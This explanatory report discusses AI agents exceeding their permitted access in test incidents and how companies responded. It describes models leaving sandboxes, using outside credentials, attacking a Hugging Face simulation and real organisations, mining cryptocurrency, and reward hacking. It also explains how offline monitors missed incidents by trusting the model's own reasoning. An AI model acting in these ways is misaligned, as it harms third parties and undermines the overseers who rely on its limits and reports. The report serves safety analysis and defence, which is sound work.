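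In most of the incidents, the agent had new access or used skills it already had. Haiku 4.5 already had the ability to send an invented tip through a web form. ROME is harder to classify because its weights were changing at the time, but it probably already knew how to run mining software, which is fairly ordinary work for a coding agent.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face to try to separate models' willingness to attack from their skill. It made the technical steps easy so that the results would depend more on a model's choices than on its hacking ability. None of eight released Claude models carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 per cent of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic had trained the variant on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task. This extra training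 had mainly changed what the model tended to do, so a test of its hacking skill might have shown no difference.

Anthropic gave models simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without leaving their sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none, so better models do not necessarily try more often. But Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files in 21 per cent of the scenarios that Help Net Security reported. Not trying to leave in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay inside its limits elsewhere.

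An agent's skill still matters, because the agent can use it to gain more access. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, reading Hugging Face's data was not one of the OpenAI models' contextual capabilities at the start of the test, but it was one of their reachable capabilities, because they were able to break through the barriers in the way. Two agents with identical logins can therefore differ greatly in what they can reach. A company that switches its agent to a model that is better at hacking should review the agent's isolation, even if the agent's permissions haven't changed.

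### Restraint inside the model and limits outside it

A developer can train a model not to take excess access, or can use software to block it from doing so. The OpenAI incident is evidence against relying on such software alone, because the models got past the isolation controls. ROME's sandboxes also did not prevent its unwanted mining.

The environments in Anthropic's four incidents were meant to be cut off from the internet but were not, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if they had been. This is a strong argument for enforcement, but enforcement depends on every outside partner setting up every test correctly. When one partner did not, the main safeguard left was the models' restraint, which failed.

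The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests.

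Anthropic prepared training tasks that could have made Mythos 5 more restrained. Each task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks. It trained a second version without them and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

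A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, and Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 midway through its training. Training from that point with a wider range of these tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. Restraint training therefore helps, but a company has a commercial reason to use less of it if customers prefer a model that keeps going.

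Training can also accidentally make a model less restrained. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that more than 10 per cent of the training environments Anthropic was using in April had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the model tried in simulations to escape its sandbox and attack other companies' systems.

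Monitoring is another limit outside the model, although most monitors are themselves AI models. Anthropic tested two monitors on three of the incidents. One, "auto mode", is part of its coding product and checks each action before it runs. The other is an offline monitor that reviews the record afterwards.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor flagged |
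|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. A program that compares an account number with a register doesn't have this weakness.

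Both companies had also switched off protections for these tests. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. But the description of a hacking exercise also triggers Anthropic's classifiers, so the tests could not have run with them on. Testers who need a model without such safeguards have to rely more on isolation.

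Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to strengthen both alignment training and external limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures in both. When an agent tries to leave its sandbox, Anthropic now blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also requires outside testers to state in the prompt which systems and actions an exercise covers.

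The best balance depends on how precisely someone can define the limit. No program at the AI company could have identified in advance that the government database charged a fee, so a model with open internet access has to detect this and stop. For the invoice agent, the company can rely mostly on enforcement. It can take away the administrator's tool, keep passwords out of the mailbox the agent reads, and have ordinary software retry a failed lookup before passing the error to the model. If the lookup still fails, the agent needs a working way to stop and pass the bill to a clerk, which the early version of Opus 4.6 did not have.
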